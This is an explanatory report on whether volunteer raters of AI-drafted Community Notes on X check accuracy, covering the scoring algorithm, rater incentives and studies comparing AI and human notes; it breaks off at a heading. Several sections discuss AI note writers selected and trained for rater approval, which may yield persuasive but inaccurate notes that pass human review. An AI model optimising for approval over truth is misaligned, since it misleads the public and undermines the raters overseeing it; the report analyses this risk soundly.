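# Does Human Rating of AI-Drafted Community Notes Still Check Their Accuracy?

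## How AI-drafted notes are rated and what would count as a real check

Community Notes is the crowdsourced fact-checking system of X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short corrections, with links to sources, for posts they think are misleading. Other volunteers, called raters, judge these notes, and a note appears publicly under the post only when raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. The system began in January 2021 as a pilot named Birdwatch, and Meta, YouTube and TikTok have since introduced their own versions. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), volunteers need at least six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record under the platform's rules.

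For more than four years, only people wrote notes. On 1 July 2025, X announced that anyone could build AI note writers, which are programs that submit notes through X's developer interface (post reprinted in The Week, 2025, *A new era for fact checking on social media*). X accepted the first AI note writers on 2 September 2025. They can write notes but not rate them.

An AI writer can produce a note from start to finish, while volunteers still decide whether the public sees it. Their ratings may not test whether the note is true. A rater might compare the note with its source, or might rate it after only reading two calm sentences and seeing a link to a news agency.

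### From a flagged post to a proposed note

Suppose a post shows a video of a flooded airport and says the flood happened yesterday. Users who suspect the footage is old can request a Community Note or ask Grok, X's AI chatbot, whether the post is true. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who all work on the system for X, describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* how signals like these sort posts into four feeds that AI writers can read. In June 2026 the smallest feed held about 430 posts a day, which had the strongest demand for a note. The largest held more than 24,000 a day, with much thinner evidence that anything was wrong. The typical post in the largest feed was about three hours old, compared with ten hours in the smallest.

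An AI writer takes the airport post from a feed, searches the web for the footage, and finds a news report from two years ago. It drafts two sentences that give the real date and link to the report. It can also decline to write a note. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months. It turned down 29% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading and another 7% because it had too little evidence.

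A new AI writer has to pass an admission test before any rater sees its work. X looks at the writer's 50 most recent trial notes. At least 95% of them must have links that load, and at least 98% must get past a program that detects harassment and abuse. Another model scores whether each note addresses the claims in the post without adding opinion. No part of the test checks whether the linked pages support the notes.

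Once X admits an AI writer, it sets the writer's daily quota by its hit rate, which is the number of its notes that raters approve minus the number they reject, divided by the total. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and a hit rate of 20% allows 500. X therefore rewards approval, and rewards accuracy only to the extent that raters do.

When raters see the airport note, purple text on the rating form labels it as written by an AI. They judge it by the same criteria as a note from a person.

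Since February 2026, Grok has also drafted what X calls collaborative notes. A contributor with a good record as a note writer flags a post, Grok drafts a note, and raters can type suggestions as well as score the draft. If raters reject it, Grok writes a new version using some of the suggestions, and this repeats until a version settles at Helpful or two weeks pass without a change (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026, *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*). By 5 May 2026, Grok had written 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts. The suggestion box is the only part of the form where raters can say in words what is wrong with a note.

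### What raters fill in

Raters mark each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and may tick tags that give their reasons. Li and Bakker list six tags for favourable ratings (addresses the claim, gives important context, is clear, has good sources, uses unbiased language, and "other") and ten for unfavourable ones. A rater who chooses Somewhat Helpful can use both sets.

"Incorrect" is one of the ten unfavourable tags. Some of the others have little to do with truth, such as those for notes that are unneeded, argumentative or hard to understand. No favourable tag means "this is true". The closest is "Good sources", which a rater can tick after reading the cited article or only the name of the outlet. The tags also lack clear definitions, according to *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), a paper on what makes fact-checking explanations helpful.

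So raters judge whether a note is helpful, and accuracy is one of several reasons for saying yes or no. This design makes some sense, because a correction can be accurate but useless, for instance when it refutes an obvious joke, and X wants raters to keep such notes off the page. But it also means we can't tell from a Helpful rating on the airport note whether the rater considered the date of the footage at all.

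### How ratings become a status

X adds up the ratings with a method that Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, summarise. Its core is a single equation, which predicts how a particular rater, u, will rate a particular note, n:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

A Helpful rating counts as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. The terms are easier than they look:

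- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the habit of this one rater, who may be generous or strict.
- f_u is a number for the rater's viewpoint and f_n a number for the note's slant. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.
- i_n is what remains for the note after habits and viewpoints have explained all they can. This remainder is the Helpfulness score.

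The program calculates the viewpoint numbers from which raters have agreed with each other in the past, without any data on their politics. In practice, the numbers correspond closely to politics, with left-leaning raters on the negative side and right-leaning raters on the positive side.

In an invented example, μ is 0.2 and two raters have the same habit, i_u = 0.1, but opposite viewpoints, f_u = 1 and f_u = −1. The first rates a note Helpful and the second rates it Not Helpful. Leaving aside one refinement, the equation fits these ratings exactly if the note has a slant of 0.5 and a Helpfulness score of 0.2. If both raters call a second note Helpful, the fit gives that note a slant of 0 and a score of 0.7. Approval from one side mostly affects the slant, while approval from both sides raises the score, which is why people call the method a bridging algorithm.

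Every quantity in the equation comes from ratings, so a note's accuracy can affect its score only through what raters do before they rate it. If the airport note has the wrong date and both raters approve it, its score is still 0.7.

The refinement is that the program pulls every note's score toward zero. A note needs a good number of ratings to overcome this pull, so notes with few ratings score low however good they are. If the score clears X's threshold, the note gets the status Currently Rated Helpful, or Helpful status for short, and everyone sees it under the post. A note that raters clearly dislike becomes Currently Rated Not Helpful. All the others stay in Needs More Ratings. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that this category also includes some notes with dozens of mostly favourable ratings, because too much of their support comes from one political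 side.

About 88% of notes never leave "Needs More Ratings" status, according to a count that DiResta (2026) published with two journalists in *Briefing* in October. Miller and colleagues found that a note generally needs at least ten ratings to reach Helpful status and at least five to reach Not Helpful. Because as few as ten people can decide whether a draft reaches a large audience, how each of them rates it matters a lot.

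### How much of the system AI now writes

The R Street Institute, a think tank, counted 93 AI-written notes in September 2025, or 0.2% of that month's total. By March 2026 the share had risen to 12.7%.

The share of notes drafted by AI then jumped. In June 2026 a single program, the Community Writer, produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes with Helpful status, according to Miller and colleagues, whose team runs it. Its notes also drew 55% of all views of displayed notes. These figures slightly understate the role of AI drafting because they leave out collaborative notes, and they also exclude AI writers run by other people.

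Newer figures are higher. The news site Indicator reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May, and it believed hobbyists and researchers ran them. By September, six accounts wrote 55% of all notes with Helpful status and more than 90% of all AI notes. DiResta reported that X itself operated all six through the Community Writer. She and her co-authors argue that X has thereby taken back much of the power it meant to give its users, though they acknowledge that a diverse set of raters still has to approve each note. For more than half of displayed notes, then, X's software drafts the text, X's algorithm adds up the votes, and the raters are the only judges from outside the company.

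In June the Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes, but its notes received just 22% of all ratings. On average, each note it proposed received about two fifths as many ratings as a note from anyone else. Per displayed note, the ratio was nearer one quarter. Miller and colleagues present this as saving volunteers' time, and part of it surely is, since the program deletes its own notes when early ratings look poor. But it also means that fewer people rate each proposed note, and the number of ratings doesn't show how carefully they looked.

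No person had proposed a note on 42% of the posts that had a displayed note in June. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that human contributors saw the AI note, found it helpful and felt no need for an alternative. That may be right, but it is equally possible that few human writers had come across the posts. Either way, raters on those posts had no human draft to compare with the AI's.

### Checking, trusting and telling true from false

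Several different things can happen in the moment before a rater presses Helpful, and ordinary speech lumps them together as "review".

**Verification** is testing a note's claims against its cited source or other evidence before rating it. A rater who opens the old news report and compares the two airport videos is verifying, and so is one who knows the airport and recognises a terminal that has since been demolished.

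**Deference** is accepting a note because of its look, its cited outlet or its author, without verifying it. It is often sensible, because if AI writers accurately report what Reuters says, a rater who approves every note with a Reuters link will be right most of the time. But deference fails when, for example, the writer matches a post to the wrong flood. The note is then false, even though the link is real, the outlet is reliable and the tone is as calm as usual.

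**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence calls for. It is narrower than deference, which can also be to a newspaper or a human expert. Raters would show automation bias if they approved AI notes that they would have checked had a person written them. The purple label could encourage this or put raters on their guard, and we cannot tell by reasoning alone which effect is stronger.

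The three terms describe what raters do, which outsiders cannot observe in millions of anonymous ratings. **Discrimination** describes a result, which is how much more often raters approve true notes than false ones. Raters who approve 60% of true notes and 20% of false ones discriminate well. Raters who approve 90% of true notes and 85% of false ones hardly discriminate, although they approve more true notes.

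Deferential raters can still approve true notes more often than false ones, because they reject sloppy notes and sloppy notes are more often false. A demanding test therefore compares true and false notes that look equally good. If the false notes get lower approval, some part of the rating process is checking facts, but if approval is the same, raters are judging the presentation.

### Accurate notes and useful raters

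People who argue about Community Notes often switch between asking whether the displayed notes are accurate and asking whether rating makes them accurate. A simple calculation shows how much the answers can differ.

If writers propose 1,000 notes, 950 of them true, and raters approve one in ten regardless of truth, X displays 95 true notes and 5 false ones. An auditor would find 95% of the displayed notes accurate, but the raters would have contributed nothing to that figure. If instead half of the 1,000 notes are false, and raters approve 10% of the true ones but only 2% of the false ones, X displays 50 true notes and 10 false ones. The auditor would find only 83% accurate, even though these raters raised accuracy from 50%.

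The first case is plausible, because notes can be accurate for reasons other than human rating. The AI writer can do its own research and filtering, and the Community Writer submits only about one in six of its drafts. In the collaborative route, according to De and colleagues, a draft must pass a gate that includes an AI model's estimate of its accuracy before any volunteer sees it. Notes also draw on the work of journalists and professional fact-checkers. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, found that at least one note in twenty relies explicitly on professional fact-checking, with a higher share on subjects such as health and politics.

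Even when published notes are accurate, it matters whether the drafts or the raters deserve the credit, because the drafts could get worse. A change of model, a bad source that many AI writers cite, or a determined effort to plant false notes would all lower the quality of what raters receive. Raters who can tell accurate notes from inaccurate ones would catch some of the bad notes. If raters can't, the published notes would get worse in proportion to the drafts, and an audit done while the drafts were good would not have revealed this weakness. To test whether raters can tell the difference, a researcher needs the notes they rejected as well as those they approved, or false notes written deliberately for an experiment.

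### Two views of the human step

Li and colleagues, three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, defend the present arrangement by arguing that trust in the system comes from who evaluates the notes, not who drafts them. They hold that human and AI drafts should enter one pool, that only people should rate them, and that a note should appear only when people of differing views approve it. X used a similar slogan when it announced AI writers: "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge." On this account, an AI draft is no more threatening than a draft from an anonymous stranger, which is what most human notes are anyway. Competition should also raise quality, since the more helpful draft wins whether a person or an AI wrote it.

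Strictly, this is a claim about trust, and people can trust a procedure that does not check facts. In an interview quoted in the forum post *The making of Community Notes*, Jay Baxter, the engineering lead of Community Notes, says that people who have disagreed a great deal in the past tend to agree that a note is helpful only when it is also very accurate. If he is right, ratings separate accurate notes from inaccurate ones even though nobody asks raters directly about truth. Partisans have good reason to look for flaws in notes they dislike, so a note they still rate helpful has passed a kind of test.

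Sceptics answer that polished text can win approval without anyone checking it. A hurried rater can see only a neutral tone, a tidy explanation and a link, all of which language models produce easily. Every AI note in the R Street Institute's data carried at least one link, compared with 87.8% of human notes, and AI notes averaged 2.2 links to human notes' 1.4. AI writers might include more links because they research more thoroughly or because they are better at looking thorough. Li and colleagues list persuasive but inaccurate notes among the risks of their proposal, so the two sides disagree about how often such notes occur and whether raters would catch them.

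Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", and cited the growing number of them on display. A sceptic can accept both points and still ask whether people's approval shows that the notes are accurate.

Accurate notes can also fail to win approval. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes running an AI note writer on election rumours and approving each draft by hand before submitting it. She had earlier followed the claim that officials rigged the ballot count against a candidate in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The state's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials all disputed the claim, and both people and AI writers proposed notes on it, but none of the notes passed the rating process. A rater who votes down a well-supported note because it favours the other side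 lowers discrimination between accurate and inaccurate notes, just as one who approves a false note because it reads well does.

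## When many ratings add up to a check, and when they do not

Raters who are careless individually can still be accurate as a group. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, worked out how often a majority vote answers a yes-or-no question correctly. If each voter is right 60% of the time and errs independently of the others, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98% of the time. *Jury Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the claim that huge groups are never wrong the Infallibility Hypothesis, and the milder claim that larger groups judge better than smaller ones the Increasing-Reliability Hypothesis. Condorcet's result requires that each voter do better than a coin toss and that voters err independently. On Community Notes, independence is the harder condition to meet.

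### Why a few careful raters can be enough

A crowd can judge notes well even if most of its members are guessing. Suppose 100 people rate a note. Twenty of them check it and always get it right, and the other 80 approve or reject it at random with equal probability. A true note gets about 60 approvals, 20 from the people who checked it and about 40 from the rest, while a false note gets only about 40. Chance typically moves these totals by four or five votes either way, so a rule that displays notes with more than 50 approvals is wrong on fewer than two notes in a hundred.

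Some errors by real raters work like coin tosses, as when one person misreads the post and another presses the wrong button. These errors affect true and false notes alike, so over many ratings they cancel out and the result reflects the judgment of the people who checked.

X's scorer does this averaging explicitly, since a note's Helpfulness score is essentially the average of the part of each rating that the rater's habits and viewpoint don't explain. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that every rater counts equally, so someone who spent ten minutes with the cited source counts as much as someone who spent four seconds with the note. If the hurried raters' errors are random, they only delay the result, because a note needs more ratings before the careful minority's signal stands out from the noise.

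### Errors that everyone shares

If the 80 careless raters stop tossing coins and instead all approve any note with a calm tone and a link to a news agency, a polished false note gets 80 approvals. A polished true note gets 100, so the careful raters still separate the two. But a clumsily written true note that pleases only half of the careless raters gets 60 approvals, and no threshold can display it while hiding the polished false note. Adding raters doesn't help, because each new batch has the same bias.

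Dietrich and List (2004) worked out the general version in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Jurors in their model never see the facts directly, but form their opinions from one shared body of evidence, as in a courtroom. Most earlier work on dependent voters had found that dependence only slows the approach to certainty. Dietrich and List found that it also lowers the limit. As the jury grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. For a rater who never leaves the rating form, the evidence is the post and the note, with its wording, its link and its purple label. Adding more such raters can firmly establish that the note looks true, but it can't correct for misleading evidence.

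Raters' opinions can fail to be independent even when no rater copies another. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions*, distinguish four meanings of independence and argue that the right one depends on what causes people's opinions, including evidence they perceive in common. Two raters who have never heard of each other are still not independent in the sense that matters if the same well-written sentence persuaded both.

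The bridging algorithm adjusts for one shared cause of error, politics. When raters on all sides give a note credit for fluent prose or a familiar outlet, the algorithm can't explain that credit by viewpoint, so the credit raises the Helpfulness score just as credit for accuracy would. If good writing lifts every rating of a well-rated note by 0.2, the score rises by nearly 0.2, a large increase when the usual threshold for display is 0.4. The effect is smaller for outlets that divide people politically, because the algorithm can explain some of the trust in them by viewpoint. It should be largest for sources that hardly anyone objects to, such as a wire agency or a weather service.

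New raters may add to the problem. Goyal and colleagues explain that the program treats people as neutral until they have rated enough notes to reveal a viewpoint. The program can't attribute any of a neutral person's approval to politics, so nearly all of it counts toward the note's score.

*Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence that raters give this kind of credit. The study examined notes on health claims and concluded that voters "frequently conflate stylistic fluency with factual accuracy".

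One possible repair is to give some raters more weight than others. Goyal and colleagues propose estimating how closely the leftover part of each rater's ratings follows the quality of notes, and giving more weight to raters for whom it follows closely. They tested the method on 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On widely seen notes, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the current method to reach the same accuracy. In simulations that added hostile ratings to the real data, it also resisted coordinated attacks better.

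But accuracy here means closeness to the score a note would eventually get from many ratings. Goyal and colleagues say that "there is no ground truth for note quality" in these records, so their program has to learn quality from the ratings. This works well against random or hostile raters. If most raters reward polish, though, the program will partly learn to treat polish as quality. It would then score careful raters who keep rejecting polished but false notes as poor judges of quality and give them less weight, even though the crowd depends on them.

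### Raters who learn to agree

X also gives raters a reason to rate alike. Since September 2022 each rater has had a Rating Impact score, which rises when their rating matches the status a note eventually gets and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. If a rater opens the link under a polished note, finds that the source doesn't support it, and marks it Not Helpful, they lose points for a correct rating if everyone else approves the note. Guessing how others will rate takes less effort than checking the source, and the guess is easy when a note is well written and has a link.

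In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that raters responded to this incentive. They rebuilt the viewpoint numbers week by week from public data and compared the months before and after the change. The share of raters on the smaller side of the political divide fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained there were closer to the middle. Among 1,202 raters active both before and after the change, the correlation between how well a note matched a rater's politics and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

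Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity, but the same numbers would appear if raters had become fairer to notes from the other side, which is what X wanted. Long-standing raters did shift more than newcomers, which fits the conformity interpretation. But the data don't record which notes were true, so they can't show whether the ratings became less informative. The incentive to conform does exist, and it penalizes raters who dissent alone. The argument for a careful minority relies on those raters.

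Wikipedia's administrator elections are a useful comparison because voters must publicly explain their votes. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 198,275 of these votes from 2003 to 2013. Later voters in an election cited less evidence of their own and more often wrote things like "per nom", meaning that they agreed with the nominator. This effect was stronger when the page already had more discussion, and especially when it had more evidence, apparently because voters assumed that someone had already assessed the candidate. A visible majority did not seem to be the cause, since the effect was stronger in close elections than in landslides.

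An AI-drafted note has a tidy explanation and a couple of links before anyone rates it. If people treat visible evidence as a sign that the checking is over, the drafting program alone can produce the effect that took dozens of voters on Wikipedia.

Chen and colleagues also found that this empty agreement did no measurable harm. Administrators whose elections contained more of it were just as active afterwards and no more likely to lose the role for misconduct. Perhaps the early voters had checked enough for everyone, or perhaps most candidates were good to begin with. Either way, 80 supporting votes could rest on a handful of assessments, and the total would be the same as if all 80 people had investigated.

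### A worked example

The number of careful raters a crowd needs depends on how readily the other raters approve notes. In a simple model, 20 people rate each note, and a note is displayed if at least 15 approve it. Some raters verify the note, and those who do catch a false note 80% of the time and then reject it. Raters who have not found anything wrong each approve a plausible note, meaning one that reads well and has a link, with probability 0.85.

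A true note then passes about 93% of the time. Now suppose the note is false and 10% of raters verify it. In that case, 8% of ratings come from someone who has caught the error. The other 92% come from raters following their usual habit, so each rating is an approval with probability 0.92 × 0.85, or about 0.78, and the note passes about 74% of the time. If half the raters verify it, the probability of approval per rating falls to 0.51 and the note passes about 2.6% of the time.

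The last column of the table assumes that 5% of the drafts are false.

| Raters who verify | Chance that one rating approves a false note | False notes that pass | Share of displayed notes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 | 93% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 0.78 | 74% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.71 | 47% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 0.65 | 23% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 2.6% | 0.14% |

When 10% of raters verify, 96% of displayed notes are true, hardly better than the 95% X would reach by displaying drafts at random. If a bad model update raised the share of false drafts from 5% to 30%, about 25% of displayed notes would be false with 10% of raters verifying, but only about 1.2% with half verifying.

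Combining ratings does magnify small differences. When 10% of raters verify, a single rating is 7 percentage points more likely to approve a true note than a false one, and after 20 ratings the gap is 19 points. When half verify, the gap grows from 34 points for one rating to about 90 after 20.

Adding raters helps only if a false note's expected approval is below the 75% that the rule requires. If 10% of raters verify the note, expected approval is 78%, and increasing the crowd to 100 raters raises the false note's chance of passing from 74% to about 82%. If 20% verify, expected approval is 71%, and the larger crowd cuts that chance from 47% to about 25%. When fewer than about 15% verify, adding raters makes a false note more likely to pass.

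All of this assumes that careful raters miss errors independently, which is optimistic. Suppose instead that one false note in five cites an article that is itself wrong, so everyone who checks it is satisfied, and that careful raters catch all the remaining false notes. They still catch 80% on average. But with half the raters verifying, about 19% of false notes now pass instead of 2.6%, and adding raters cannot push the figure below that, because the notes with the bad source always get through. Dietrich and List's limit therefore applies even to raters who open the link.

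The example greatly simplifies X's real scorer, which weighs agreement across viewpoints instead of counting approvals against a fixed number. People also choose which notes to rate. Real approval is much rarer than 85%. Only about one in eleven of the Community Writer's submissions in June 2026 reached Helpful status, often because too few people rated them. The example's percentages are therefore not estimates for X, but they show that the share of raters who verify has a very large effect within a fairly narrow range.

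### Selection for approval

The example also assumes that the false drafts are a random sample of false notes. But the Community Writer chooses which drafts to submit largely by predicting whether raters will approve them, as Miller and colleagues describe.

Two models draft the notes. Grok 4.20 works from detailed instructions to be convincing, concise, objective and well sourced. CN Grok is a version that the team trained further on Community Notes data, including what people had found helpful in the past. Both can search the web and X, and each can write up to three drafts for a post or decline to write. ClaimOpinion, a small text classifier trained on past rating tags and note outcomes, then picks the best draft from each model. It also scores notes in X's admission test.

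The surviving drafts go through several filters, which Miller and colleagues call rejectors. The Helpfulness Rejector is another Grok model, trained to predict whether a note will reach Helpful status. It is stricter when users have shown less demand for a note on the post. The Recent Context Rejector compares each draft with the program's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures (notes that raters rejected or that the program withdrew after poor ratings) and blocks drafts that repeat a recognisable mistake.

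After a note is submitted, another model checks its ratings every minute. It can delete the note after three or four ratings if it is very confident that the note will fail, and it needs less confidence from the fifth rating on. It bases this on how many people on each side of the political divide approved of the note and which tags they ticked, such as the one for poor sourcing. If a note stays up but has not reached Helpful status after an hour, the program may try a revised version, and may try again after three hours. Over four weeks in June, the program drafted notes about 240,000 times and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 reached Helpful status.

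Nearly every step here uses approval as its target. This probably removes many bad notes, because raters do reject many errors and a model can learn which ones. It also changes which errors remain. Suppose 100 drafts include 80 true notes, 10 with errors that raters would notice and 10 with errors that they would miss. A filter that predicts approval perfectly removes the 10 with noticeable errors. Accuracy rises from 80% to about 89%, but raters would miss every remaining error. They could approve every remaining note, and the system would look successful to an observer.

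Picking the best of several drafts could even make notes less accurate. An honest note about the flooded airport might have to say that the footage appears to come from an earlier storm, but that nobody has confirmed the date. A draft that wrongly states the date as fact would be shorter and clearer, so a classifier that has learned what people like may score it higher, and so may people. Miller and colleagues' results do not show how often this happens. They tested the deletion model by itself but did not test each filter separately, and they judged the program as a whole by ratings and status, not by fact-checking its notes.

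The errors that people catch tend to be noticeable. An article on AI note writers in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2025) described a proposed note claiming that an MSNBC clip of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. The protest had in fact taken place that same month, and news organisations had covered it extensively. The note never reached Helpful status, but screenshots of the draft spread anyway, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. Plenty of raters could have recognised the protest without opening a link. But the case is weak evidence that raters check accuracy, because most notes never reach Helpful status, and a note can fail simply because few people rated it.

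### Where the program does check

One of the Community Writer's filters, the Screenshot Rejector, tests evidence more directly. It handles notes on posts with pictures or video. It receives a screenshot of the post, with several frames if there is a video, and full-page screenshots of the sources that the note cites. If the note claims that a clip is old or out of context, the cited page has to contain an exact match for the clip. A draft that fails on the first try gets three more tries and must pass all of them.

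For the airport note, this filter does roughly what a conscientious volunteer would do, which is to open the old news report and check whether it shows the same footage. The check is automated and happens before any person sees the draft, and it might catch the false note with a real link and a reliable outlet that deferential raters would approve. But a matching picture does not show whether the number in a note on inflation is right, and the filter does not apply to notes on text-only posts.

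The other steps do some indirect checking. The writing models research each post, and the Helpfulness Rejector has the same search tools, so it can use facts when they help it predict approval.

Early deletion also gives careful raters more influence than the averages suggest, because a couple of rejections among the first five ratings can get a note deleted before the hurried majority rates it. Under the worked example's assumptions, the chance that at least one of the first five raters catches a false note is about one in three if 10% of raters verify notes, and about 92% if half do. But one rejection may not be enough, since true notes attract some too, and two partisans who dislike a true note can get it deleted just as easily.

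### The warning about persuasive but inaccurate notes

Li and colleagues warned of persuasive but inaccurate notes. Their own proposal to train models on raters' feedback, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback, increases that risk, because a model trained this way will learn to write notes that raters approve of even when the notes are inaccurate. They also suggest that X may have to adjust its scorer so that polish does not give AI notes too much of an advantage over more substantial human ones.

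They reply that open competition and diverse raters limit the danger, because ratings then work like natural selection and reward the models that write the most helpful notes.

Competition between notes can indeed help check accuracy with little effort from raters. If one note dates the airport footage to yesterday's storm and another to a flood two years ago, a rater knows without opening anything that at least one is wrong, and has a reason to look. But this requires a rival note on the same post, and many posts with a displayed note have no rival written by a person. The Community Writer rarely supplies one. When drafts from both of its models pass every filter, it submits CN Grok's, and in June it could also submit Grok 4.20's on only a random 10% of posts. Another filter, the Revision Rejector, holds back second attempts that differ too little from the first. These rules save volunteers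 time, but they also mean volunteers less often see two answers to the same question. Where rival notes do exist, they compete for approval, so a shared bias toward polish among raters favors the most polished note.

The argument for relying on diverse raters is strongest for political notes, where opponents have a motive to look for flaws. Few people have a stake in when an airport flooded, so raters on the left and right have the same reasons to approve a note about it. Raters with different kinds of knowledge would be more useful there, such as a pilot or someone who lives nearby. X's scorer doesn't measure this, and ten raters split evenly between left and right may include nobody who has ever seen the airport.

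## What scores and tags reveal about scrutiny

The worked example depended on the share of raters who verify a note. X publishes the ratings that people submit, but these records show only what each rater decided, when, and some of the reasons, not what the rater did before rating. Researchers therefore have to infer scrutiny from its effects, and most of the effects they have found have more than one explanation.

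### What X publishes and what it leaves out

X releases all notes, ratings and contributor data daily and publishes its scoring program, according to the Community Notes code repository. One table holds the text of the notes, another holds the ratings, and a third, the status history, lists the statuses each note has received and when. The R Street Institute studied the seven months from September 2025 using records of 423,915 notes and 35.5 million ratings. It identified the AI writers from a table of contributors, because X gives them a separate enrolment code.

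On 20 December 2025, a rater gave a Helpful rating to a note about the gaps in X's published recommendation code. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2025) reproduces the record of that rating, which contains the note's number, a pseudonymous code for the rater, the time to the millisecond, the rating level, and a one or zero for each tag. Only the "important context" tag has a one. The note cited three web pages, but the record does not show whether the rater opened any of them or how long the rater spent on the note.

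According to *Download Data*, an official guide from Birdwatch's early period, X takes ratings directly from the rating form and adds only minimal metadata, such as identifiers and the time. X may have added columns since, and the copy of the guide in Birdwatch Archive is unofficial. But the R Street Institute, working with data up to March 2026, had no measure of reading time either. To put a value on volunteers' work, it assumed that each rating took 1.5 minutes, including reading the post, weighing the note and its sources, and choosing a level and tags. According to a description from Princeton, raters who request their personal archive from X get a ratings file that lists only the note, level, time and tags for each rating.

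Birdwatch asked raters on its early form whether they agreed with the note. That question, which it later removed, came closer to asking about truth than anything on the present form.

X's tables do not list raters' viewpoint numbers, but anyone can calculate them by running the published scorer on the ratings.

Deleted notes are harder to recover. Under the Birdwatch guide's rules, the text of a deleted note disappears from all later downloads, leaving only its number, creation time, author code and status history. Each download also leaves out anything less than 48 hours old. If X still follows both rules, the text of a note deleted on its first day never appears in the public downloads, so even a researcher who saves every daily file would miss it. The Community Writer withdraws its weakest notes within hours, as the previous section described.

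The withdrawn notes include the drafts that raters most clearly disliked, and some of those were presumably false. An audit without them makes the AI writer's drafts look better than they were. It may also make the raters look worse than they are, because the missing notes are the ones where raters had the best chance to catch a mistake.

### AI and human notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker compared the notes from their own AI writer with human notes on the same posts. From November 2025 to January 2026, their program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5 mini decided whether a note was worth writing and drafted it. The program had no access to notes other people had proposed. Human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on about half of these posts. Li and Bakker kept only ratings from people with a viewpoint number, which left 108,169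 ratings from 42,521 raters.

Comparing the final statuses of human and AI notes would have been unfair. When a post had both, the human note came first 66% of the time, because AI writers see a post only after enough users have flagged it. Human notes therefore collected a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes, and having fewer ratings held down the AI notes' scores. In the raw figures, 18.0% of human notes and 13.1% of AI notes reached Helpful status, while 4.1% of human notes and 1.1% of AI notes were Not Helpful.

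Li and Bakker mainly analysed the individual ratings. On the average AI note, 90% of neutral raters chose Helpful, compared with 77% on the average human note. The figures were 80% and 68% among left-leaning raters, and 73% and 67% among right-leaning raters. They then fitted a model that accounts for generous raters and widely liked notes. For a rater in the political centre, AI authorship added about 0.10 to a rating on the 0-to-1 scale. This advantage shrinks toward both extremes, and faster on the right. Their coefficients imply that it disappears at a viewpoint of about 0.55 on the right and about −1 on the left.

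One explanation is that the AI notes were more even-handed and that people without a strong political view noticed this most. But such people have the least reason to look for flaws, so they may accept a tidy note more readily. Either way, their approval raises the note's Helpfulness score.

The advantage also varied by subject. It was largest for posts about health and conspiracy theories, and close to zero for posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker point out that health claims have plenty of authoritative sources, while their program had no tools for detecting generated images. This variation is mild evidence that raters respond to substance. The same models wrote all the notes in the same style, so if raters responded only to style, the advantage should have been about the same on every subject. But a note about a generated image often has no news report to cite, so it may look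 weaker as well as being weaker.

Li and Bakker also tested whether simple features of the text explain the AI notes' advantage. Their AI notes were longer than the human ones (36 words against 27) and harder to read (about tenth-grade level against seventh), but neither length nor difficulty predicted ratings. Toxic language lowered ratings, and links raised them for human notes. Adjusting for all these features and for emotional tone reduced the AI advantage only from 0.104 to 0.088.

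This rules out the simplest version of the sceptics' argument, that raters just reward longer and more learned-sounding notes. Raters could still be rewarding orderly, confident explanations, because a word count and a reading-grade formula don't measure those qualities. The remaining 0.088 could come from accuracy or from some unmeasured quality of the writing.

The AI notes' advantage also shrinks under stricter comparisons. Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, which left 13,721 ratings on 663 posts. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. In a separate comparison of 1,020 pairs of AI and human notes using X's own scores, the AI note scored higher in 52.3%. When every post counted equally, however many notes it had, that figure fell to 46.4% and the average difference was almost exactly zero.

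### When raters score both notes the same

Some raters judged both an AI note and a human note on the same post, giving 21,978 direct comparisons by 10,345 people. In 71.0% of these comparisons, the rater gave both notes the same level. The rater preferred the AI note in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%.

Two notes on one post often make the same correction from similar evidence, and a careful rater should then score them equally. The ties could also arise if raters hardly look at the notes and judge the post instead, approving any correction of a claim they already think is false.

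High approval rates also produce many ties by chance. Suppose raters approve 80% of AI notes and 70% of human notes, and judge each note independently. They would approve both 56% of the time and reject both 6% of the time, so 62% of pairs would be ties. The observed 71% is not far above that, so Li and Bakker's ties are weak evidence either way. A rater may also have learned from the first note they saw what was wrong with the second, and the data do not show which note came first.

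### The reasons raters tick

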